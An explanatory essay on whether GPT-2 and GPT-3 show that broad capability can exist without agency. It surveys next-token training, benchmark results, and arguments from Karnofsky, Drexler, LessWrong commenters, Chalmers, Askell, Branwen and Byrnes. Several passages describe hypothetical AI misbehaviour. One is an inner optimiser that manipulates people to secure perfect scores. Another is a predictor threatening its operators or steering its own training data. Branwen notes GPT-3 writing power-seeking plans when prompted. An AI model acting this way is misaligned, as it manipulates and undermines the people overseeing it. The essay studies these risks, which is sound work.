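# GPT-2 and GPT-3 as evidence that general capability does not require agency

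## What were GPT-2 and GPT-3, and what kind of AI did earlier risk arguments assume?

GPT-2 and GPT-3 are language models, which are programs that take in text and assign probabilities to what might come next. The AI company OpenAI published GPT-2 in February 2019 and GPT-3 in May 2020. It trained both only to predict the next word or word-piece in a huge body of text, most of it from the web. Both models nonetheless did a range of other tasks, such as translating, answering trivia questions and adding small numbers, and GPT-3 sometimes did them rather well.

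That mattered to people thinking about the dangers of advanced AI, because most of them had pictured a capable AI as an agent, a system that chooses its outputs for their expected effect on some outcome it pursues. OpenAI gave neither model an outcome in the world to pursue. Some alignment researchers (people who study how to make AI systems do what their makers intend) and some philosophers concluded that broad capability does not require agency, and that much of the case for AI risk therefore did not apply to such systems. Others disagreed, and much of the disagreement is about what a text predictor computes.

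### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Common words have their own tokens, and rare words are made up of several smaller ones. The smallest tokens are single bytes, so the model can handle any string, including one with typing errors.

Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of its probability on "Paris", a little on words like "a" or "located", and very little on each of the fifty thousand others. Training compares these probabilities with the token that comes next in the text. If the model gave that token probability p, the loss is −log p, using the natural logarithm. The loss is 1.39 when p is 0.25 and 0.69 when p is 0.5. It is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches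 zero.

Over a whole text of tokens s₁ to sₙ the costs add up to the loss:

loss = −[log p(s₁) + log p(s₂ | s₁) + … + log p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)]

The bar means "given". Because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, this sum equals minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives the whole text. For example, if a text has two tokens with probabilities 0.25 and 0.5, the whole text has probability 0.125, and −log 0.125 is 2.08, which is 1.39 plus 0.69. Lowering the loss is therefore the same as making real text more probable.

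After each batch of text, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, or weights (the numbers inside the network that determine its output), slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. Researchers call a model with only this training a base model, to distinguish it from one later trained on instructions or rewards.

After training, the model outputs a probability for each possible next token. To produce text, a separate, simple routine uses these probabilities to pick one token, appends it to the input and runs the model again, a process called sampling. The routine can always take the most probable token, or it can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, sometimes from only the few most likely tokens. For multiple-choice tests, testers often generate no text and just check which of the offered answers the model gives the highest probability. A report that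 GPT-3 got a question right can therefore mean either that it generated the correct answer or that it gave the correct option the highest probability.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) speculated that a large enough language model would begin to learn tasks such as translation because doing so improves its predictions. They then tested the idea. A system for one task has to estimate the probability of an output given an input. A general system also has to take account of which task it is doing, and ordinary language can carry that information because an instruction is itself text. The web also contains many tasks that people carry out in passing, as when a writer quotes a French phrase and then glosses it in English. A model that predicts the gloss well has learned some translation.

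To get varied text of decent quality, OpenAI collected web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to, keeping only links that had earned at least three "karma" points from other users. This produced about 8 million documents, totaling 40 gigabytes. OpenAI trained four models of different sizes and called the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, GPT-2. Without further training, it beat the best earlier results on seven of eight standard tests of text prediction.

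Its results on other tasks were more mixed. In a test of conversational questions about a document, GPT-2 matched or beat three of four baseline systems that, unlike GPT-2, had trained on more than 127,000 question-answer pairs made for the task. Its translations from French were poor but better than those of several systems built to learn translation without paired examples. This surprised Radford and colleagues, because they had filtered out pages in other languages, which left only about 10 megabytes of French. To get summaries, they added the internet abbreviation "TL;DR:" after a news article and let the model continue. The summaries barely outscored three sentences picked at random from the article, but the score fell by 6.4 points without the abbreviation, so the cue did affect the output. Radford and colleagues considered GPT-2 suggestive as research but far from usable in practice.

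GPT-3 had much the same design as GPT-2 but was more than a hundred times larger. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) describes a model with 175 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens. Filtered pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, supplied about 60 per cent of the training mix. The rest came from a larger version of the Reddit-linked collection, two sets of books and English Wikipedia.

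Brown and colleagues also systematically studied what they called in-context learning, in which a model does a new task from instructions or examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. A *zero-shot* prompt contains an instruction but no examples, a *one-shot* prompt adds one worked example, and a *few-shot* prompt adds as many as fit, typically 10 to 100. A few-shot prompt for translation lists English sentences with their French versions and ends with an untranslated English sentence, which the model translates by continuing the list. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) uses the same three categories and credits GPT-2 with first showing the potential of using one language model for many tasks without updating it.

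The two papers share several tests, which allows a rough comparison. Perplexity expresses the loss per word as a number of options, so a perplexity of 20 means that the model's average uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among 20 equally likely words. F1 measures how much a model's answers overlap with reference answers, and BLEU measures how much its translations overlap with reference translations. Both are given here on a scale from 0 to 100.

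| | GPT-2 (Radford and colleagues) | GPT-3 (Brown and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 175 billion |
| Longest input | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
| Perplexity on Penn Treebank, a set of older news text (lower is better) | 35.8 | 20.5 |
| Questions in conversation about a document, zero-shot | 55 F1 | 81.5 F1 |
| French to English, with examples in the prompt | 11.5 BLEU | 39.2 BLEU |
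| Factual questions from Natural Questions, with examples in the prompt | 4.1% | 29.9% |

GPT-3's best results were also competitive with those of specialised systems. On a trivia test, it answered 71.2 per cent of questions correctly in the few-shot setting. The best comparable system, trained for question answering and able to search 21 million documents, scored 68 per cent. In another experiment, Brown and colleagues showed people news articles of about 200 words, some by human journalists and some by GPT-3. The readers told them apart 52 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. They correctly identified articles by a deliberately bad model 86 per cent of the time.

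Arithmetic is perhaps the most interesting case, since people don't usually think of adding as a kind of writing. With solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, 80 per cent of three-digit additions and about a quarter of four-digit ones. A smaller version with 13 billion parameters got only about half of the two-digit sums right. To check whether GPT-3 could have seen the answers, Brown and colleagues searched its training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found 17. Its wrong answers often came from failing to carry a one, which looks more like a mistake in calculation than in recall.

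It is less clear how much of this is learning in any strong sense. Brown and colleagues left open whether the examples in a prompt teach the model a new task or only help it recognise one from training, and they thought the answer might vary by task. The ability to translate must come from training. Removing stray punctuation from a word is a better candidate for a task learned from the prompt, since GPT-3 succeeded 8 per cent of the time with only an instruction and 67 per cent of the time when given examples.

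GPT-3 was new in the range of tasks that one model could do. Before it, engineers usually fine-tuned a pre-trained model, training it further on thousands or hundreds of thousands of labelled examples of one task, then started again for the next. OpenAI did not fine-tune GPT-3. The model could still do many tasks, though it did little better than chance at some, such as judging whether one sentence implies another. Size seemed to account for most of the difference from GPT-2. Participants in a discussion recorded in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) found it remarkable that such abilities had come merely from a larger model and more data.

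Brown and colleagues did not think prediction would always be enough. They wrote that useful systems such as virtual assistants "might be better thought of as taking goal-directed actions", and they listed reinforcement learning among the promising next steps. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour leads to higher reward. For example, a program learning a game this way plays many rounds, receives a reward when it wins, and becomes more likely to repeat the moves that preceded the wins. Such systems were much closer to what writers on AI risk had in mind.

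### The agent in the risk arguments

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) summarises the argument as he understood it, though he was critical of it. Holden Karnofsky was then co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities. The Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was a charity focused on the dangers of advanced AI. On Karnofsky's summary, the institute expected that within 20 to 100 years someone might build an artificial general intelligence, or AGI, far more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. The AGI would have a utility function, a rule that scores every outcome on one scale, and would act to maximise the score. Humans would be unable to stop it. Since the things humans value are a tiny part of everything a utility function could favour, an AGI built without extreme care would in effect wipe humanity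 out.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom later gave the best-known book-length treatment of such risks in *Superintelligence* (2014). Karnofsky questioned an early premise of the argument, that a very intelligent system would have a utility function that it acts to maximise. He found that the institute's supporters mostly took this for granted. They often referred him to a 2008 paper by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, which built the premise into its definition of an artificial intelligence as a system that "has goals which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world".

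Karnofsky's counterexample was Google Maps. The program considers several routes, scores each by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. If you dislike the route you change the settings or ignore it, and the program has no reason to trick you into taking it. He called software of this kind a tool and set it against an agent by writing out what each does:

- A tool (1) calculates which action would maximise some parameter, given the data it has, and (2) summarises the calculation for a user, including the likely consequences and the alternatives.
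- An agent (1) makes the same calculation and (2) executes the action.

Karnofsky argued that an agent is dangerous because of its last step, acting on the options it has scored, and that in nearly all existing software a programmer can replace that step with a report. He therefore thought the "default picture" of how general intelligence would arrive should be tool AI, which supplies information or answers but does not itself act to reach goals. He admitted he was not highly confident that intelligence always separates so neatly into scoring options and acting on them.

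If it does, the gain in safety would be large. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster from an AGI agent above 90 per cent, even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the proof that its goals were benign. With a tool, people could look at its reasoning and experiment first.

Karnofsky answered three objections he had heard in conversation. The first was that AGI would come from a program rewriting its own code, and that such a program must be an agent. He saw no reason why the program could not stop after a set number of rewrites and produce a better tool. The second was that a tool would gather data in dangerous ways. He answered that it would treat its data as fixed and, if it needed more, report why. The third was that somebody would build an agent anyway, to gain power before rivals did. He more or less accepted this danger, but he thought a programmer that reckless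 was unlikely to apply the institute's theory of benign goals, so the remedy had to be security against such people.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute and its best-known writer, replied at length the same year. *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, a forum post from eleven years later, summarizes his reply as two claims, that tool AI is nontrivial and that it is not obviously how AGI should or will come about. Yudkowsky's objection was that the phrase "tool AI" concealed most of the work of building one, not that a tool was the wrong thing to build. The same post quotes the essayist Gwern Branwen's later argument that tools would lose out to more useful agents.

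Yudkowsky mainly objected to the second step, the report to the user, which sounds harmless. Reporting a route on a map is easy, but for a hard problem the system might propose a DNA sequence and assert that the resulting protein cures cancer, and no human could check that claim by reading an explanation. The designers would therefore have to tell the system to make its reports understandable, accurate, or satisfying. Written as mathematics, any such instruction becomes something like modeling the user, predicting what each possible message would do to the user's beliefs, and picking the message that scores best, so the system would already be choosing its outputs for their effect on a person. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter in which someone asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The system replies that death is certain and near, and the patient believes it and commits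 suicide, which eliminates the disease at no treatment cost.

He also doubted that the first step could be as simple as Karnofsky described. No program can score every possible action, so a general problem-solver has to search cleverly, and for hard enough problems that means doing original research and writing new programs. And he denied that tools were the norm in software. Computers reallocate their memory without a person's approval, and trading programs place orders within microseconds the same way. He argued that people overlook the many programs like these because the ones they notice are those that require their input.

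The objection about reports seems to me the most damaging to Karnofsky's scheme as he wrote it, because the scheme relies on that step alone for safety.

Both men still assumed that the powerful part of the system would calculate which action best serves some criterion. They disagreed about what would happen if that calculation could affect the world only through a human.

### Drexler's services

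In January 2019, K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, published *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Drexler (2019) objected that studies of superintelligence had borrowed their central idea from an idealised model of human decision-makers. He proposed looking at how organisations produce AI systems and what they use them for. Research and development produces systems that perform tasks, which he called services, such as translating a document or designing a component. One such service can be developing new services. As AI automates more of that work, the collection of services grows until it covers practically anything people want done, at a level beyond human ability. Drexler called the result comprehensive AI services.

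In this model, general intelligence belongs to the whole collection and its capacity to expand, and no single member needs broad goals. People could still build agents, but these would be "a class of service-providing products", and progress would not depend on them. Drexler expected self-improvement to happen across a distributed research process, rather than in one program rewriting itself, as earlier writers had imagined. People could guide and monitor that process from outside.

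Two of his more specific theses bear on language models. He held that engineers can restrict a system to a narrow task without restricting its knowledge. In his example, wide knowledge of the world makes a translation system better without giving it anything to do besides translate. He also held that training a system by reinforcement learning does not by itself make it seek reward. He still warned that comprehensive services could empower bad actors and make dangerous agents easier to build, and he thought the conditions for keeping agent-like behaviour from emerging needed more study.

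OpenAI published GPT-2 the following month. Both of Karnofsky's definitions require a step that scores actions by their results, and OpenAI had not built one into the model. The network outputs probabilities for the next token, and the sampling routine picks one. The text went to a human reader, as a tool's report would, but without the explanation of reasons that Karnofsky wanted. Brown and colleagues later listed the difficulty of interpreting GPT-3's decisions among its limitations. Drexler had argued that broad capabilities are best built by combining well-focused ones, whereas OpenAI got them by training a single network on a single task.

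## Who concluded from these models that capability does not require agency?

The debate about agency in GPT-2 and GPT-3 involves four separate claims, which are easy to run together. From weakest to strongest, they are:

1. GPT-2 and GPT-3 are not agents.
2. A system can be competent at a broad range of tasks without being an agent.
3. Developers will probably build general AI this way.
4. General AI of this kind would therefore be safe.

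A person can accept any of these claims and reject the next. GPT-2 and GPT-3 might lack goals but be too weak to be evidence about general competence. Even if broad competence without agency is possible, developers might still build agents because customers want them. A system with no goals of its own could still be dangerous if someone asked it for help with a weapon. None of the writers discussed here claimed that such AI would be safe. Those who thought text prediction might lead to general AI presented this only as a possibility.

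### Superintelligence without a maximiser

*Implications of GPT-2*, a short post, appeared in 2019 on LessWrong, a forum with a long history of debate about AI risk. A commenter credits its central argument to a user called Gurkenglas, who was impressed enough by GPT-2 to suggest that a future version might make a decisive difference to AI safety. The plan starts from the Turing test, in which a human judge converses by text and tries to tell whether the other party is human. The judge writes one half of the transcript and the language model writes the other. If the model passes, it can stand in for a person, and in particular for an AI safety researcher. Many copies could then work together in HCH, a scheme in which someone answers a hard question by passing parts of it to copies of themselves, who can do the same in turn. Gurkenglas noted that generating text takes much less computing than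 training, so running many copies would require comparatively little.

In the comments, Gurkenglas traced the intelligence of these imaginary researchers to the training task. Some writing on the web is intelligent, and a model that can tell how intelligent a speaker is will better predict that speaker's next words, so training favours this ability. A model that is bad at this will produce text that only sounds deep, but a good enough one will produce intelligent speech.

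Gurkenglas called this "a source of superintelligence that doesn't automatically run into utility maximizers" and added that it did not look like Drexler's alternative, AI services, either. Commenters soon showed why the qualifier "automatically" was important.

One commenter asked whether GPT-2 was a maximiser after all, since its training minimises a loss. Gurkenglas answered that a utility maximiser chooses actions by predicting how much utility each will bring, whereas training only adjusts weights to improve a score. In this view, training involved no model of the world and no actions such as manipulating a human or inventing proteins. The commenter replied that the weights might contain an implicit model of the world, and Gurkenglas conceded the point. This meant that a predictor could no longer be considered harmless on the grounds that it knew nothing about the world outside the text.

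The same commenter described how a very capable predictor might do harm to get a perfect score. Suppose training has produced a network whose goal is the lowest possible loss on its current prediction, and which cannot distinguish this run from any other with the same input. Suppose also that some output would lead people to run the network many more times on that input, in circumstances where its prediction is certain to be scored as correct. If the network gives that output, most of the runs it might be in have a perfect score. The output therefore serves the network's goal, even if it works by manipulating someone. The commenter stressed that such a network would not have to care about the future, only about the score on its present run.

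Gurkenglas answered that training rewards only accuracy on the next token, so it gives a model no reason to value keeping a conversation going, and that people add the chat format only after training has ended. Gurkenglas added that a model that reasoned in the way described would do worse in training, because its predictions there don't influence which texts it receives next. Gurkenglas also asked what it could mean to minimise the loss when people use the model to write something new, since there is then no true next token to compare its prediction with.

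The commenter thought that developers who want a model that copes with new text need some pressure toward simplicity as well as accuracy, because the surest way to predict the training texts is to store them. That pressure might happen to favour a network with a simple goal. After more thought, the commenter decided that this scenario was a case of an inner optimiser (or mesa-optimiser), a trained network that itself searches for outputs that serve an objective of its own. Without one, a predictor would "attempt" only what its original training examples defined as success.

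Gurkenglas had also made an exception for inner optimisers, so the two ended up closer to agreement than they began. Both accepted that the danger requires the network to have acquired a goal, and neither had shown how likely training is to produce one. Later that year, Steven Byrnes wrote posts about what such training rewards.

Others in the thread doubted that GPT-2 was progress toward superintelligence. One participant was "pretty sure" that it could not correctly continue "if we sort the list [3,1,2,2] we get [1,". The participant then became less confident, because web pages may contain "2,3" more often than "3,2", and a model could therefore get the order right without sorting anything. Finding the median of five numbers seemed a better test. After GPT-3 came out, somebody cited its arithmetic and accused the participant of moving the goalposts by making an exception for problems that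 differ from the training data only in their labels. The participant replied that "X+1=2" and "Y+1=2" are the same problem with different labels, but "1+1" and "1+2" are not. By that definition GPT-3's additions counted as new problems, although the original doubt had been about GPT-2.

Gurkenglas therefore extrapolated far, from two existing models to the claim that even a superintelligence need not be a maximiser. That claim doesn't establish that such a system would be safe. The plan was to have copies of the model do safety research, which would be pointless if lacking a utility function already made the model safe.

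### Prediction as a general ability

Scott Alexander published *GPT-2 As Step Toward General Intelligence* on his blog, Slate Star Codex, in February 2019. A machine learning researcher had written to him that GPT-2 was just "a brute-force statistical pattern matcher" that blends up the internet. Alexander more or less accepted the description but denied that it set GPT-2 apart from people. The post does not argue that capability can exist without agency, though people sometimes group it with that claim.

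Alexander made his case by describing a series of increasingly careful plagiarists. The first copies a sentence about mitochondria word for word, the second changes a few words, and the third changes the sentence's structure. The last keeps only the concept and can express it in any words, which is no longer considered plagiarism. Alexander thought GPT-2 wrote its fantasy battles in this last way, by reducing many human battle scenes to the concept of one and building a new scene from that. He thought humans do the same, but better, because their brains are more powerful.

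The premise behind this comes from a companion post, *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?*, in which Alexander described the brain as a prediction machine. A reader who sees "I'm going to the restaurant to get a bite to" fills in the last word before consciously thinking about it. When several words would fit, the brain gives each a weight, much as a language model does. Alexander admitted it would be an exaggeration to say the brain does nothing else, but he considered prediction "a pretty general algorithm". If so, a better text predictor is a step toward general intelligence, because it is a stronger version of the process that produces general intelligence in humans.

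The argument works whether or not GPT-2 has goals. If human brains are largely predictors, then at least one kind of predictor has goals, so we cannot infer a lack of goals from the training task alone. The inference might still hold if human goals come from some other part of the brain, but that would need a separate argument. Later writers have mostly used the essay for its original purpose. *Against LLM Reductionism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes it to support the view that "pattern matching" and "look-up tables" are bad descriptions of language models.

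Alexander's essay therefore addresses broad competence but not agency. He also did not conclude that language models were safe. The title of a 2022 essay on his later blog, Astral Codex Ten, suggested that it might be bad that the leading AI companies could not control their own systems.

### Chalmers's mindless path

The best-known statement from a philosopher came after GPT-3. *Philosophers On GPT-3* (Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues, July 2020) collected nine philosophers' first reactions to the model. They included David Chalmers of New York University, known mainly for his work on consciousness.

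Chalmers saw no major new technology in GPT-3, but he ranked it among the most interesting and important AI systems ever made because it showed "hints of general intelligence". Earlier systems had done well in single domains such as game-playing, whereas GPT-3 could play chess and Go, though not especially well, and also write computer programs from a few informal instructions.

His favourite example came from graduate school, where his laboratory used letter-string puzzles to test for intelligence. If abc changes to abd, what should iijjkk change to? A good answer is iijjll, which requires treating each pair of letters as a single letter. His fellow student Melanie Mitchell had spent years writing a program called Copycat to solve such puzzles. When she tried them on GPT-3, it did reasonably well. Copycat was still better, but OpenAI had done nothing to prepare GPT-3 for the task.

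GPT-3 fascinated Chalmers because it suggested "a potential mindless path to artificial general intelligence". He reasoned that the training is mindless, since it only analyses the statistics of language, but that doing this really well takes some of the capacities that make up general intelligence. He thought GPT-3 had developed glimmers of them. He was more interested in where the technology was heading than in GPT-3 itself, which he said was full of glitches and mistakes. He guessed that human-level AI was probably still decades away, though getting closer.

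He then asked four questions about GPT-3 and gave tentative answers. Was it intelligent? At least weakly, if behaviour is the measure. Was it conscious? He was open to the idea, as he was for a worm with 302 neurons, and expected any such consciousness to be far simpler than a human's. Did it understand what it wrote? He called this the big question and left it unsettled, because GPT-3 never connects its words to perception and action. On agency he was more definite:

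- GPT-3 "does not look much like an agent", since it seems to have no goals or preferences beyond completing text.
- It is more like a chameleon that can take the shape of many different agents.
- Alternatively, it may be an engine that can drive many agents from under the hood, in which case "perhaps" those larger systems are the ones to assess for agency.

Chalmers used "mindless path" to describe the training, and he thought the trained network might be conscious, though readers who quote the phrase can easily take it to describe the result. His remarks about goals, in a separate paragraph, concerned GPT-3 as it stood in 2020. Together the two passages support the idea that some general ability can exist without much agency, but they do not predict that general AI will lack goals. He expected language models to be limited in principle in perception and action, and he suggested overcoming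 those limits by coupling the models to other mechanisms. A system with those additions might well be an agent driven by a language model, and later in 2020 Leo Gao sketched how to build one.

Chalmers did not find the prospect reassuring either. His reasons for asking whether anyone should develop and deploy GPT-3 at all included bias, deception, the loss of jobs and the possibility that it could lead to general AI.

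### No fixed identity

Amanda Askell, then a research scientist at OpenAI, observed in the same collection that GPT-3 has no coherent identity or set of beliefs from one context to another. If the prompt introduces the speaker as Sarah, who likes science, the model calls itself Sarah and praises science, but if the speaker is Bob, who thinks science is nonsense, it calls itself Bob and criticizes science. Askell explained that many different agents wrote the training text and the model picked up the patterns of all of them.

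This is a concrete example of Chalmers's chameleon, and it is good evidence that the attitudes GPT-3 expresses are not its own in any lasting sense. It is weaker evidence that the model has no aim at all, because an actor may play Sarah one night and Bob the next and want the same thing from both performances. Ruling out such an aim would require looking at what stays constant across the roles. For GPT-3, the obvious candidate is completing the text, which Chalmers had set aside.

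Askell drew no conclusion about agency in general, and she said GPT-3 was not a human-level AI. She was mainly interested in the range of tasks it could do. She compared fine-tuning to cramming for one exam, and in-context learning to walking into a series of exam rooms and doing fairly well after a look at each paper. She tested this with an invented language, Roish, and GPT-3 identified the rule from the prompt. But she had begun to doubt that anyone could easily distinguish generalising to a new task from recombining old material.

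Carlos Montemayor, a philosopher at San Francisco State University, came close to denying that a system can be competent at language without being an agent. He argued that people use language to satisfy needs that depend on their surroundings, and that only agents living in an environment have such needs and care about satisfying them. In his view, communication also requires shared attention and trust. GPT-3 has none of this, so he thought its output looks like language but the model is far from genuinely communicating.

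Montemayor and Chalmers agree that GPT-3 has little in common with an agent, but they differ over what it is competent at. GPT-3 had a fair amount of competence, without any needs or social life, if competence means producing the right answer. But if it means communicating as people do, GPT-3's lack of agency is a reason to deny that it has this competence. Arguments about AI risk depend only on the first sense, because a working plan for an attack is dangerous whether or not its source was communicating as people do.

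### The same results as grounds for alarm

Gwern Branwen, the essayist who had argued that tool AIs would lose out to agents, read GPT-3 as a warning. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) he agreed that prediction alone had produced broad competence, and he was more impressed by it than Chalmers was. He found GPT-3 "scary" because OpenAI had done so little to get there. The design dated from early 2018, and OpenAI had trained the model by about the crudest method available, on text alone, with a dataset small enough to fit on a laptop. He put the cost at around five million dollars, which is trivial for a government, and models were still improving with size at the predicted rate.

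Branwen explained the models' competence by tracing what a model has to learn as its loss falls. He measured the loss in bits per character, where a guess between two equally likely options counts as one bit. A model that has learned nothing needs 8 bits per character. Learning how often letters and spaces occur lowers this to about 5, and learning which words exist lowers it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, the model's sentences start to make sense.

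After that, important abilities make only tiny differences to the score. In the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream", a model that guesses between "he" and "she" at random loses one bit on that choice. Averaged over the sentence's 73 characters, that is less than 0.02 bits per character, yet any human reader would notice the mistake. Keeping track of who is alive in a story, or of what a dozen scheming dinner guests believe about one another, improves the score by even less per character. Branwen put human performance at about 0.7 bits per character and thought the best models were more than 0.4 bits short of it. Everything they still failed to understand was in that gap, and he concluded that "nothing less than true understanding will suffice for ideal prediction".

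He had known this argument for years but had not found it convincing. Even if perfect prediction requires understanding, as it may, a real model might need more text than exists, or might keep absorbing trivia and never learn to reason. GPT-3 changed his mind because it improved at a practical size and price. The improvement had also come without a forecast, and he did not know what abilities a further drop in loss would bring. As far as he knew, nobody else did either. He thought that experts who had not foreseen GPT-3 could not credibly assure the public that general AI was far away, and that their reassurances about risk were uninformative because they would have offered them whether or not the risk was real.

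None of that depends on whether GPT-3 has goals. Someone could grant that it has none and still be alarmed at how quickly and unpredictably its abilities were growing, especially if they expected other people to supply the goals, as Branwen did. He thought developers would plug models like GPT-3 into other systems to provide an understanding of the world. He imagined a much larger model, trained on video and robotics data as well as text, as the backbone of an agent that learns by reinforcement and plans ahead. In a note dated October 2025, he judged that his own forecast had "roughly" come true.

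Another early reader thought GPT-3 was relevant to the danger that Gurkenglas and the commenter had set aside. In a discussion that appears with *A postmortem of my predictions about GPT-3 from 21 March 2019*, one contributor wondered why GPT-3 should need 50 examples to work out that the task is addition. The contributor also noticed that larger models need fewer examples, which suggested that some general reasoning ability grows with size. The contributor took the results as some evidence for worries about inner alignment, the problem that a trained network may end up with an objective its developers did not intend. OpenAI's training produced the ability to learn from examples in a prompt without anyone building it in, which makes other unplanned abilities more plausible. However, GPT-3's test scores do not show that training also produces unplanned goals.

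Branwen later denied even the weakest claim on the scale. He did so in an appendix that must date from 2022 or later, because it discusses SayCan, a Google robot system from that year. He argued that models like GPT-3 "learn to imitate agents and thus become agents when prompted appropriately". People wrote the training text, and people plan and pursue goals. A model that predicts their writing well has to represent how they do this, and a prompt can bring out that behaviour. Given a suitable role, GPT-3 will write a half-coherent plan for taking power. SayCan's robot, when connected to a language model, could follow an instruction to fetch a can of Coke by working through the steps. Branwen wrote that critics whose definition of "agent" excludes this need another word for systems that are dangerous in the same way.

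Chalmers had looked at much the same behaviour and attributed the agency to the characters, or to the larger system, not the model. The pseudonymous writer Janus made a similar objection to Branwen, suggesting that calling GPT an agent that cares only about playing roles is like calling physics an agent that cares only about evolving the universe according to its laws. Branwen accepted the comparison and said that such descriptions are often useful because, for example, it is quicker to predict a river's course by treating it as "trying" to reach low ground than by computing every current. He suspected that the same shortcut might be useful to a large network, even if its training data contained no people. But he gave no example of this, and he said that how much data it would take, and what kind, was an empirical question.

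## Why would training on text prediction leave a system without goals?

In August 2019 Steven Byrnes, who was working on AI safety, tried to explain exactly why a predictor should differ from the agents in older arguments about AI risk. He wrote about self-supervised learning, in which a training program hides part of the data and trains a system to predict it from the rest. Examples include predicting the next token in a text or the next frames of a video. To predict a film of a falling rock, a system has to learn that rocks stop when they reach the ground. Byrnes thought it a real possibility, though far from certain, that this kind of training alone could produce general AI.

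Byrnes expected self-supervised learning to produce a different kind of system from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning improves a model of the world and the channel through which the system acts as a unit, while self-supervised learning produces more or less just the model. The model's outputs are guesses about hidden data, and people have to build something around the model to make it useful. Byrnes suggested asking it how a human would most likely find a cure for Alzheimer's disease in a world without general AI. To answer, the system would have to predict what people do, as it learned to in training, but it would not have to want a cure.

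His safety claim was only that such a system would not use its model of the world to plan toward real-world consequences if its designers kept to certain constraints. He thought such planning was the worst danger, but not the only one.

### Correction after the fact

Byrnes expected readers to object that a system trained to predict will try to make its data more predictable. It might, for example, threaten its operators until they give it files containing only zeros. His answer relies on gradient descent, the procedure that adjusted the weights of GPT-2 and GPT-3. After a bad prediction about text that somebody has already chosen, gradient descent changes the model so that it would have been more likely to predict that particular text correctly.

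Byrnes also stipulated that the designers fix the training data and its order before training starts. The model's outputs then cannot change what it receives next, a point Gurkenglas also made. A model that happened to develop a habit of trying to get easier files would not get them, so training would not strengthen the habit. Byrnes thought later steps of gradient descent would be just as likely to discard it at random.

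Training strengthens any pattern that improves prediction, including patterns the designers never thought of. If a computer took longer to read a 1 from memory than a 0, and the model had access to the timing, the model would learn to use the delay. Byrnes considered this a security flaw that engineers could fix, because a model that uses the delay predicts better without influencing anything.

The contrast with reinforcement learning is clearest in the two objectives. Training adjusts the weights, written θ, to do one of the following:

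prediction: minimise L(θ) = E[ −Σₜ log p(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁) ], where the text s comes from D

reinforcement learning: maximise J(θ) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ], where the actions come from π

E is an average. In the prediction objective, the sum is the loss on a whole text, and D is the collection of training texts. In the reinforcement objective, π is the system's policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation, and rₜ is the reward after action t. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count less.

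Changing the weights changes p and π, but not the texts in D. In reinforcement learning, the system's actions help determine which situations it meets and therefore which rewards it gets, so an action that brings no reward now can still raise J if it leads to large rewards later.

The individual training updates differ in the same way. Prediction training raises the probability of whichever token came next in the text. The simplest kind of reinforcement learning raises the probability of the action the system took, in proportion to the total reward that followed. Multiplying by that reward makes the update depend on the action's long-term consequences, and prediction training has no equivalent step.

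### An example with two words

Suppose in the training data the word B follows a certain phrase 80 per cent of the time and the word A follows it 20 per cent of the time. The text after A is formulaic, so the lowest possible average loss on it is 5. The text after B is harder to predict, and the lowest possible average loss on it is 50.

Suppose the next word in the training data is B 80% of the time and A the other 20%, and the later text has an average loss of 50 after B and 5 after A. If a predictor gives B the probability b, its average loss on that word is −0.8 log b − 0.2 log(1 − b). Its average loss on the later text is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 50 = 41, whatever b is, because the data determine which word occurs.

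Suppose a second system writes the word itself. People then give it text of the kind that follows that word and reward it for low loss on this later text. If it writes B with probability b, its average loss on the later text is 5 + 45b.

| Probability of B | Predictor: loss on the word | Predictor: loss on later text | Rewarded system: loss on later text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 41 | 5 |
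| 0.1 | 1.86 | 41 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 41 | 27.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 41 | 41 |
| 0.95 | 0.64 | 41 | 47.75 |

The predictor does best by giving B a probability of 0.8, the rate at which B occurs, while the rewarded system does best by never writing B. The reward favours steering toward easy text, even though both systems predict later text equally well and are scored on it with the same loss. If people generate text by randomly sampling words from the predictor, it will write B about 80 per cent of the time and reach the hard text just as often.

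### Byrnes's second thoughts

Within weeks Byrnes had become less confident. His argument had assumed that the data was fixed in advance, and he now considered what might happen in an interactive environment, where a system's inputs depend on its earlier outputs or internal states. Someone might ask a future system to complete the sentence "A promising, under-explored solar cell material is" and then train it further on journal articles about whatever material it named. This would be a sensible way to prepare the system for follow-up questions, but its answer would determine its later training data.

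Byrnes thought a system might start to take into account what it would read after its prediction, even if its training scored only the next word. Choosing between "a" and "an" after "I bought" requires some idea of the word after that. He imagined a system that compares several possible continuations of a text and bases its prediction on the most coherent one. Suppose the next word could be "pyrite" or "hematite", and that articles about pyrite tend to be implausible nonsense while those about hematite are clear. The continuation that begins with "pyrite" would include a baffling article and so be less coherent. The system might answer "hematite" because of what it would have to read afterwards.

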